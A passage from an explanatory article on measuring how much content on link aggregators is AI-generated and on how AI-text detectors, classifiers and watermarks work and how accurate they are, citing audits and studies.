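| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

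A long post on Medium was about three times as likely to be AI-generated as one on Substack. Two aggregators could therefore have very different shares of AI-generated submissions just because their users link to different sites.

The main weakness is the sample, because people who install an AI detector are unusual readers and Pangram has data only on what they chose to look at. Its chief executive, Max Spero, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the true figures are probably higher, since these people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but some may have installed the extension because their feeds were already full of AI text, which would make the figures too high. Pangram also sells the detector that produced the figures, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

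The only figure for links, as opposed to posts, is old and rough. In 2024, Pangram advertised on its *AI Internet Map* that 3% of links shared on Reddit led to AI-generated content.

### Half of new articles on the web

Estimates for the whole web are much higher. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, tested 55,400 English-language articles drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Averaged over the three detectors, the share of new articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presents this plateau as a sign that machines have not taken over, but cautions that many articles now mix human and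 machine writing, which makes the two harder to separate than a chart suggests.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) put the AI-written share at only 10%, using an open version of Pangram on 10,000 pages from July 2026. Most of the disagreement with Graphite comes from the age of the pages. Pew sampled everything in the archive, including pages from long before ChatGPT, while Graphite sorted articles by publication date. Among pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release, Pew's share was over a third.

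Neither figure carries over to a link aggregator. A crawler collects pages whether or not anyone wants to read them, so a site that generates 10,000 product guides counts 10,000 times. On an aggregator, someone has to choose to submit each article. Suppose half of all new articles are machine-written, but a machine-written article is only a tenth as likely to be submitted. The queue will then contain 100 machine-written articles for every 1,000 human ones, a share of about 9%. Votes then filter the submissions again. Graphite suspects that AI-generated articles get less traffic, and says that they largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT.

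Submitters who want traffic work against this selection by posting in bulk. Aggregators also link to a different mix of sites than the web studies sampled. Graphite accepted only pages with a machine-readable label identifying them as articles, which a programmer's hand-built blog may lack. In Pew's January 2026 sample, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains, 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov. An aggregator whose users like university pages and personal blogs will start with a lower share of machine-written pages than the web as a whole.

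### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

All of these percentages are shares of text that a detector flagged, so they include its false positives and leave out its false negatives:

flagged share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

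Suppose a detector flags 10% of submissions and has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20%. The true share of machine-written submissions is (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.79, or about 11.4%. In a sample of 1,000 submissions, 114 would be machine-written. The detector would correctly flag about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the 886 human ones, for a total of 100 flags, or 10% of the sample.

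The correction is only as good as the two error rates, and people rarely know them for the feed they are measuring. The table keeps the false negative rate at 20% and varies the false positive rate:

| Flagged share | True share if the false positive rate is 0.5% | If it is 1% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 10.3% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | below zero |

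The uncertainty hardly matters when 10% of submissions are flagged, but when 2% are flagged, the machine-written share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 2%. A negative estimate means that at least one of the assumed rates is wrong or that chance has distorted a small sample.

When the share of machine-written articles is larger, missed articles distort the estimate more than false positives do. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 10% of articles, but misses half of the machine-written ones because submitters have reworked their drafts, the true share is about 18%.

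Spero estimates Pangram's false positive rate at about one in 10,000. When Graphite tested Pangram on articles dated before ChatGPT, the detector marked 1.84% of them as mostly AI, more than 180 times that rate. Graphite's method may explain part of the difference, since it counted AI-assisted passages as AI and some of the articles may have been rewritten since. Pew avoided later rewrites by testing pages that Common Crawl had saved before ChatGPT's release, but the open version of Pangram it used still flagged about 1% of those on .com domains.

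Adjusting for Graphite's error rates lowers the figure for top-level Reddit posts from 11.6% to about 10%, and the share of replies that Pangram did not judge to be human from 1.9% to less than 0.1%. Graphite's own estimate for the web drops only from 49.9% to 49.6%. These error rates are for web articles and may not apply to Reddit posts, but the adjustment shows how much the estimate for replies depends on an error rate that nobody has settled.

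Trends are harder to identify on university pages. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Pew's detector flagged between 0.3% and 0.6% of .edu pages, presumably all or nearly all by mistake. The share was 1.7% in January 2024, 0.6% six months later and 1.0% in January 2026. The last three figures come from roughly 20, 9 and 16 flagged pages, so a few more or fewer could create or erase a trend.

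A test the size of lcamtuf's has the same problem. If people had written all 140 of his stories, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would still flag three or more of them about one time in six. A sample that small could show that a tenth of the top stories were machine-written, but it could not distinguish a share of 1% from none.

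## How software tells generated text from human text

Detectors work because chatbots write in a narrow range of styles. lcamtuf calls a model's default voice "quasi-deterministic", because asking for the same essay twice produces two that sound alike. Each of a model's mannerisms also occurs in human writing, but one person is very unlikely to have all of them.

Suppose that each of five habits appears in 10% of human articles and 60% of a model's articles. A reader who treats any single habit as proof will wrongly flag at least 10% of human articles. If the habits are independent, all five occur together in 0.1^5 of human articles, or one in 100,000, and in 0.6^5 of the model's articles, or about 8%. The contrast is weaker in practice because real habits are not independent, and a writer who likes one formal transition probably likes others. But a detector can combine far more than five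 clues. Text that a model has only edited also picks up some of its habits. Shan and colleagues found "notably" about 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "additionally" about six times as often.

The narrow style seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and its developer turns it into a chatbot by training it further to answer questions helpfully. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that detectors tend to mistake a base model's output for human writing. Detectors are therefore probably recognizing the style that the later training adds.

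Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are, and others learn the chatbot style from examples. Watermark detectors look for a pattern that the model's developer built into its output.

### Perplexity

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually a likely one. A detector can run this process over a finished text by giving a model the opening words, looking up the probability it assigns to the token that came next, and repeating this for each later token.

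Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and reversing the sign gives the log-perplexity of the text:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Here L is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability of the first one. Perplexity itself is e raised to this power.

Suppose a text begins "The database crashed because", and a model gives the next four tokens these probabilities: "the" 0.5, "disk" 0.4, "was" 0.8 and "full" 0.25. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.92, −0.22 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is about 0.80 and the perplexity about 2.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If the author had written "haunted" instead of "full", with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be 5.

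The simplest detector marks a text as machine-written if its perplexity is below a cut-off. According to *DetectGPT* (2023), thresholding the average log-probability was then the most common way to detect generated text without training on examples. Early commercial tools also measured "burstiness". Roitman (2025), in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, quotes a definition of it as the change in perplexity over the course of a document. A text in which a few surprising phrases interrupt plain ones has high burstiness, which these tools counted as evidence of a human author.

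A perplexity cut-off wrongly flags human text as generated when that text appeared often in the model's training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence. Models can predict nearly every word of it, so its perplexity is very low. A link aggregator would have the same problem with famous old essays and articles that quote standard software licences.

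The opposite mistake occurs when a person gives a model an odd request. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the request, but a detector has only the answer to work from. Few texts mention capybaras and black holes together, so the log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for human writing, and a simple cut-off would have classified the text as human. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem.

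### DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried to replace the single cut-off with a baseline calculated for each text. DetectGPT gets its baseline by altering the text slightly, in three steps:

1. A second language model, such as T5, produces many copies of the text with small changes in wording.
2. The scoring model calculates the log-probability of the original and of every copy.
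3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's value. A large difference indicates machine-written text.

If the scoring model generated the text, most of the words are ones to which it assigns high probability, so almost any change makes the text less probable. A person doesn't choose words by those probabilities, so a change to human text is more likely to leave its probability about the same or even raise it. Suppose a generated paragraph has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and its altered copies average −2.4, a drop of 0.4. A human paragraph might have −3.0 and its copies −3.1, a drop of 0.1. In the paper's terms, machine-written text tends to lie near a local peak of the log-probability function, where the curvature is negative.

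DetectGPT is slow because it must score each altered copy of a text separately, and Emi and Spero used 100 copies per text when they tested it. It was also designed for cases where the detector can run the model that wrote the text. Outsiders can't run a closed model, although smaller public models can stand in with reasonable accuracy. DetectGPT probably doesn't solve the problem of familiar text either, since altering a sentence that a model has memorized also makes it much less probable.

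*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) doesn't need the altered copies. The model already assigns a probability to every possible word at each position, so the detector can calculate how probable the model's own choice would be on average. If a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. The model would generate the first word half the time, so the average for its own choices would be −1.04. The first word is 0.35 above that average, and each of the others is 0.35 below it. The detector adds up these differences for the words in the text and divides the total by its standard deviation, the typical size of a difference due to chance. A text whose words are consistently more probable than the model's average gets a high score.

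Binoculars uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. It first calculates the text's log-perplexity with one model. Then it measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other, which Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. Suppose that at some position one model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The negative logarithms of the second pair are 0.22 and 1.61, and weighting them by the first pair gives 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.92. The detector averages this over all positions and divides:

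Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models on the text

The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's choice of words would be in the same passage. In a story about a capybara astrophysicist, many continuations are plausible, so the models spread their predictions over more words and the denominator rises along with the numerator. Human texts score about 1 on average. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. That score was well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly marked the text as machine-written, whereas DetectGPT classified it as human.

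Dividing by cross-perplexity corrects for a strange request but not for memorization. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. They argue that this is consistent with what the score measures, which is how likely a language model is to be able to produce the text. A model that has memorized the Constitution could produce it. This explains the score fairly, but it doesn't help an author whose work a site has removed.

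Detectors that rely on word probabilities, such as Fast-DetectGPT, have fallen behind trained classifiers. They use small public models to imitate the word choices of much larger ones, and Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that text from the GPT-4 family was already the hardest to recognize this way. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on human writing, the same writing after edits by newer models, and texts those models had written from scratch. Fast-DetectGPT classified 90.6% correctly when separating fully generated text from the rest, close to the 92.3% of an earlier Pangram classifier. When separating human text from anything a model had written or edited, it classified only 69.1% correctly, against Pangram's 80.7%.

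Binoculars got 31.4% on the first task in the same comparison, but its accuracy and its other reported score on both tasks are what a detector would get by marking every text as AI. This may be because low scores indicate machine text on Binoculars, while high scores do on the other detectors. Whatever the cause, the threshold failed, so the result shows little about how well Binoculars' scores separate human from AI text. Three of the four researchers also worked at Pangram, which sells a competing product. Academics still use the older methods, as the Reddit studies did, partly because they are free and anyone can inspect the calculation.

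### Learning from matched pairs

Developers train a classifier by showing a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusting it whenever it gives a wrong answer, until it can label new texts. They don't specify what machine text looks like. OpenAI released such a classifier and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Building an accurate classifier is difficult partly because it is hard to choose the right examples.

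A network will use any difference between the two sets of examples, including irrelevant ones. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the machine texts are essays on leadership, it can classify every text correctly by topic alone. Pangram therefore pairs each human document in the training set with what Emi and Spero call a synthetic mirror, a machine-written document on the same subject and of about the same length.

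Pangram could mirror the programmer's article about her database failure by asking a chatbot to suggest a title for it and then write an article of about 1,500 words with that title. For a product review, the request might specify the star rating, the name of the business and the length. Sometimes the request includes the document's opening sentences, so that the model has to continue in the author's tone, which makes the pair harder to tell apart and more useful for training. The developers also remove giveaways, such as an opening line that offers "an essay about" the topic, because otherwise the network would learn to look only for those.

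A detector can still learn irrelevant clues. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) describes an early attempt to add Wikipedia articles to the training data. The dataset had garbled the phonetic spelling of names in the human articles, and the network learned to recognize the garbling. It did very well on test articles from the same dataset but poorly on articles staff had collected from Wikipedia by hand.

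Adding more pairs at random soon stops helping. In Pangram's experiments, progress levelled off at about 40,000 examples per type of writing, and even with a million examples in total, accuracy did not exceed 98%. Most pairs were so easy that the network had nothing left to learn from them. The company had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, and mirroring them all would have been extremely expensive. So it searched for the difficult ones, a technique called hard negative mining ("negative" here means human-written):

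1. Train a first classifier on a random sample of human documents and their mirrors, about 360,000 examples.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human documents and collect those that it wrongly marks as AI.
3. Take a random selection of these mistakes, up to 10,000 for each type of writing, and generate a mirror for each.
4. Add the mistakes and their mirrors to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

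The mirrors are necessary in step 3. If Pangram added only stiff encyclopedia entries labelled "human", the network could learn that stiff encyclopedia entries are always human. With a machine-written entry on the same subject beside each one, the network has to find a difference in the writing.

This process reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents that Pangram had kept out of the search. The rate for email fell from 6.60% to zero in the test, even though Pangram had left email out of training. This suggests that the network had learned something general rather than just memorizing the difficult documents.

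Two further choices make Pangram lean toward missing machine text rather than falsely accusing people. Training penalizes mistakes on human documents much more heavily than mistakes on machine-written ones. The developers then set the threshold for flagging text using millions of evaluation documents.

A classifier trained this way may depend on the kinds of writing its developers collected. More than half of the 2024 pool was business and product reviews, and it had no separate category for blog posts, which make up much of what people submit to Hacker News. By March 2025, Emi was listing blog posts and websites among the training material.

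New chatbots also test a classifier, because it can't be trained on a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and within 12 hours Pangram's chief executive announced that the company's detector recognized GPT-5's writing about as well as earlier models' writing, without retraining, according to Roitman on the company's blog. If so, chatbots' writing has common traits across generations and companies. Pangram has still kept retraining and enlarging its classifier. Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

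A site can now also ask a general-purpose chatbot whether AI wrote a text, instead of using a specialized classifier. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested this by asking leading models to estimate how much of a document was AI-written, and counted the document as flagged if the estimate was at least half. The models also had to judge whether the ideas came from a person or a machine, a distinction that Pangram does not make. Across models, combined accuracy on the two questions had a 0.94 correlation with general ability. Each new generation of chatbots may therefore be better at recognizing machine-written text, including its own, even without training for the task.

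### From windows to a whole article

A classifier usually evaluates a long article in sections. Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words and divides longer texts into windows. For each window, it returns a label (human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated), a score between 0 and 1, and a confidence level.

The site then has to turn the segments' labels into one decision. Pangram's *Inference API* documentation shows a sample response for a text with ten segments. Seven are AI-generated, two are AI-assisted and one is human, so the response gives fractions of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and labels the text "Mixed". A site that acts on mostly AI-generated articles would use the 0.70, while one that objects to any AI involvement would add the AI-assisted fraction and use 0.90.

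Researchers combine the labels in different ways. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates the percentage of a book's windows that carry any label other than "human-written" and sorts books into those with no AI text (0%), light AI text (up to 25%) and substantial AI text (over 25%). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an older version of Pangram, which scored an article's segments and then gave the whole article one label. The study merged seven labels into three and counted both "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" as mixed. Counting "Likely AI" as AI-generated would also have been reasonable, and would have given a higher share of AI-generated articles from the same results.

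The number of marked windows a site requires before acting matters more as texts get longer. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks one human window in 1,000, and that these mistakes are independent. A site that acts on a single marked window would wrongly act on about 1% of human articles with ten windows and 63% of human books with 1,000 windows. Requiring a quarter of the windows to be marked nearly eliminates this risk, but lets through a human article with one generated section.

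A label also applies to the whole window, not to each sentence in it. Pangram is accurate only to a resolution of about 75 words, so a short human passage surrounded by machine text may be labeled as machine text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) questions whether anyone should treat Pangram's labels as evidence of origin regardless of context. Its informal trials of Pangram 4.1 were too loosely controlled to measure accuracy, but the objection is sound for individual sentences, so a moderator should not quote one sentence from a marked window as machine-written. Aggregators accept links to AI translations, reference lists and PDFs, but the paper notes that Pangram's model card (its technical description) excludes the first two from the detector's intended use and warns about errors in text extracted from PDFs.

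### Estimating how much a model changed

About two-thirds of the writing requests in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations were for changes to text the user supplied, according to an OpenAI study that Thai and colleagues cite. A yes-or-no detector handles this kind of edited text badly. When Thai and colleagues gave Pangram's earlier classifier texts that a model had polished to different degrees, nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

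A detector can look for the boundary between a paragraph written by a person and one written by a model, but there is no boundary to find when a model has rephrased every sentence of a person's draft. EditLens, the method behind Pangram since version 3.0, instead estimates how much the model changed the draft.

To train it, the researchers collected human texts and had three models edit them using 303 different instructions, from correcting mistakes to making a text more descriptive. Since they had both versions, they could measure the change. One of their two measures uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine distance between the draft's list a and the edited version's list b is:

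cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The distance between the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The other measure counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the draft. It ignores deletions, so a text that a model has only shortened counts as unchanged.

The network then learns to predict the measured change from the edited text alone. The best version estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of several ordered groups, then averages the groups' values, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if four groups have values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.6.

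To check that the measures match human judgment, three people experienced in reading AI text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the more heavily edited one. Agreement among the three and the cosine measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but there was still some disagreement about which edits were larger.

Pangram illustrates the scores with a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, which ChatGPT edited in three ways:

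| Instruction to ChatGPT | Score | Pangram 3.0's label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in Ishiguro's style | 0.89 | Fully AI |

A person drafted the version in Ishiguro's style, so it is still AI-edited text, but the model replaced so much of the wording that the detector could no longer distinguish it from fully generated text. The cut-offs also vary between versions. Shan and colleagues used a smaller public version of EditLens that counts scores below 0.16 as human and scores above 0.63 as AI-generated. If its scores were comparable, the "more vibrant" paragraph would count as AI-generated there and as moderately edited in Pangram's product. A site that wanted to allow light editing would have to choose its own cut-off and test it on the version it used.

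Further tests indicate that the score tracks AI involvement rather than editing in general. When a model edited human text, the score rose by 0.38 on average, but when a model edited text that was already AI-generated, it fell by 0.05. When human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by an average of 0.33. The score therefore cannot show who wrote the first draft. An article may score 0.6 because a model wrote it and a person thoroughly revised it, or because a person wrote it and a model revised it.

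*MixDetect* applies the same idea to individual words, so it could show a moderator where the changes are concentrated. Its overall estimates rank texts in nearly the same order as those of EditLens, with correlations of 0.913 and 0.939 on two datasets.

### Watermarks

A model's developer can make detection easier by planting a statistical pattern in the text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known design, which divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. Before each new token, software uses the preceding few tokens and a secret key to select a fixed share of the vocabulary as green, then slightly raises the probability of every green token. The selection changes at each step, so readers don't see the same favoured words repeatedly.

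Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count how many tokens in a text are green. In a text without the watermark, the selection has nothing to do with the author's choices, so the green share stays close to the expected one, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. The z-score measures how far the count is from that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 250 of a text's 400 tokens are green. The expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 400), or 10, so z = (250 − 200) / 10 = 5. If the tokens were independent, chance alone would produce a score that high in about one in 3.5 million texts. A text of 100 tokens with the same green share would have a z of only 2.5, which chance would produce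 in about one in 160 texts. The real rates are somewhat higher, because the simple z-score gives more false positives than the theory predicts, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

Companies now use watermarks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers that serve its market to mark generated content, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that several major providers signed the accompanying code of practice. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally chooses among them at random. SynthID-Text instead chooses using numbers derived from a key and the preceding words, without favoring a fixed list of words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices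 fit those numbers.

An aggregator would currently have trouble getting access to watermark detection. Each company has its own key, so a site would have to test every article with every company's detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, but Anthropic offers detection only as a private preview. Eligible organizations include regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some businesses that need to check their own output. A site that wants to screen links from strangers doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

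Outsiders can't easily detect a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine from Claude's responses alone whether the model had a watermark. A published test failed to detect one in any of ten initial configurations, although Anthropic states that the model is watermarked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but Claude refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the planned verdict inconclusive. Even a successful test of this kind would show only that a model marks its output, not that the model wrote a particular blog post.

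A site with access to one company's detector would also miss text from other models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Watermarking normally happens as the model chooses each word, so a person running a private copy can leave that step out. Researchers have also trained watermarks into the weights, but this requires the developer's cooperation and doesn't add a mark to models that people have already downloaded. If 60% of machine-written submissions came from models whose detectors a site could use, and the mark were readable in 80% of those, the site would catch 48% of all machine-written submissions. The absence of a mark would then be weak evidence that a person wrote the article.

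Software can fail to read the mark even in text from a supported model. Short texts contain too few word choices, and facts and code often leave only one correct next word. According to Anthropic, a detected mark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the entire original. A submitter can also remove the mark from a machine-written article by having an unmarked model paraphrase it.

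## How accurate detectors are and where they fail

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on articles written entirely by a person or entirely by a chatbot, though detectors still have the poor reputation they earned around 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own. Even the best ones do much worse on very short texts, on imitations of a particular author, and on human drafts that a model has reworded, which aggregators probably receive often.

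### The Chicago audit

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors at the University of Chicago and declared no financial interest in the outcome. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to each text, on the same subject and of about the same length.

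Three of the detectors were commercial services (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai). The fourth was a free classifier called RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained to recognize the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. With every threshold at 0.5, the error rates were:

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI-generated texts missed (lowest and highest of the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
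| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Originality.ai wrongly flagged only about one human text in 900, but it missed more than a third of the text generated by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa flagged almost every text, human or AI, so it missed almost no AI text.

A score of 0.5 means something different on each detector's scale, so the researchers also picked, for each detector and genre, the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI-generated texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged. Blog posts are the genre closest to what people submit to Hacker News. At these thresholds, Pangram and Originality.ai flagged no human blog posts, and GPTZero flagged 0.5%. Pangram missed at most 1% of the posts from any one AI model, Originality.ai at most 2.1% and GPTZero at most 4.5%. These results overstate the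 accuracy of all the detectors, since the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same texts they used for the test.

A count of zero false positives also doesn't prove that a detector never flags human writing. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human blog posts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of texts, or about one in 660, would have the same chance of flagging none in the full set of 1,992.

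The audit also reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Pangram's lowest value for any genre and model was 0.9979. RoBERTa's values ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. On news they were below 0.5 for all four models, which means RoBERTa usually gave human-written news a higher AI score than AI-generated news.

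*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that open-source detectors misclassify up to 78% of human text. That figure comes from RoBERTa alone, on news articles, at the tuned threshold. It is also hard to reconcile with *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, in which Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.7% of them, compared with 95% of the human texts in the Chicago study.

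Different kinds of text could explain some of that gap, as could a mix-up of the detector's two output labels. The mix-up is a guess, but if the auditors mistook the probability of "human" for the probability of "AI", RoBERTa flagged about 5% of the human texts and missed at least 98% of the generated ones. Either way, the detector is useless against current models, and its failure isn't evidence about newer free detectors such as Binoculars.

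### Capping false positives first

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector stays within the cap, and compares how many AI-generated texts each one still misses:

| Detector | Missed with a cap of 0.5% | Missed with a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
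| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's drop from 100% to almost nothing comes from how it scores texts. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because it gave those few texts scores near 1. No threshold in that range could bring the rate below 0.5%, so the only way to stay under the cap was to flag nothing. An aggregator that picked GPTZero for its good average performance could therefore have no stricter setting to switch to.

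The audit also tried a 0.01% cap on false positives, but its sample is too small to test that, since one wrongly flagged text out of 1,992 is already 0.05%.

### Very short texts

About 8% of the audit's texts had fewer than 50 words, and the researchers examined these separately. They left out Originality.ai because it did not score some of them. On these short texts, Pangram's false positive rate rose to 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's rose to 3.0% and 3.3%. Outside news, GPTZero missed up to 20% of the short AI-generated texts and Pangram up to 6.7%. Miss rates were highest for news, where GPTZero missed 44% of Claude Opus 4's texts and Pangram 22%, but judging from the percentages, there were probably only nine news texts per model.

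A detector can't judge text as short as a title and can hardly judge the two sentences that introduce many Show HN projects. Some longer texts are unsuitable too. Emi advises Pangram's customers not to screen outlines, short bullet lists, mathematics, template-based writing or instruction manuals. Pangram's model card for version 3.3 adds tables of contents to the types of text more prone to error. People often submit software documentation and release notes to programming sites, and a filter would do best to skip them.

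### Newer models and imitated styles

The models in the Chicago audit date from 2025 or earlier. In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also collected 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 established authors split evenly among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

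Each model then wrote two passages for each author. For one, Epoch AI showed the model samples of the author's work and asked for a new piece in the same style. For the other, it gave the model only a plain request of a few words on the same topic. This produced 297 passages of each kind:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
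| Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of bloggers missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitations of fiction writers missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitations of scientists missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

So the newer models' default style was no harder to recognize than the older ones'. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a consistent result from a smaller test, in which Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on 200 texts by recent models, which included Reddit posts and news articles. Both sets of results will become outdated. Epoch AI used models and detector versions available in June 2026, so a site that buys a detector now should repeat the test with the chatbots its users have since moved to.

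Detectors have trouble with AI text that imitates a particular writer, though less with blog posts than the overall figures suggest. Pangram missed 4% of the passages imitating bloggers and a quarter of those imitating scientists. Gemini's scientific passages were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of 33. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, since a model had written every word. If a site treated "mixed" as a detection, Pangram's overall miss rate would fall from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Submitters may produce this kind of text without trying to hide anything, since people who use a chatbot to write for their own blogs have an obvious reason to want the result to sound like them.

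In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction. Jabarian and Imas found that it wrongly flagged 0.25% of excerpts from novels. Epoch AI tested a later version on short stories by known writers, while Jabarian and Imas used novels from before 2000. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, and a site can't assume that an error rate measured on one collection of fiction or blogs will hold for another.

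Published figures contradict one another on how well detectors catch deliberately disguised text. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI-generated texts through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram missed no more than 5% of any group, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports Pangram's own result that its latest version caught 98.8% of texts from 13 such tools. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts and found that fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites remained detectable after disguise, with Pangram doing no better than GPTZero. The tests differ in tools, detector versions and genre, so no single figure describes how well a detector performs on disguised text. Scientific prose was also the hardest genre in Epoch AI's test.

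### False alarms on ordinary web pages

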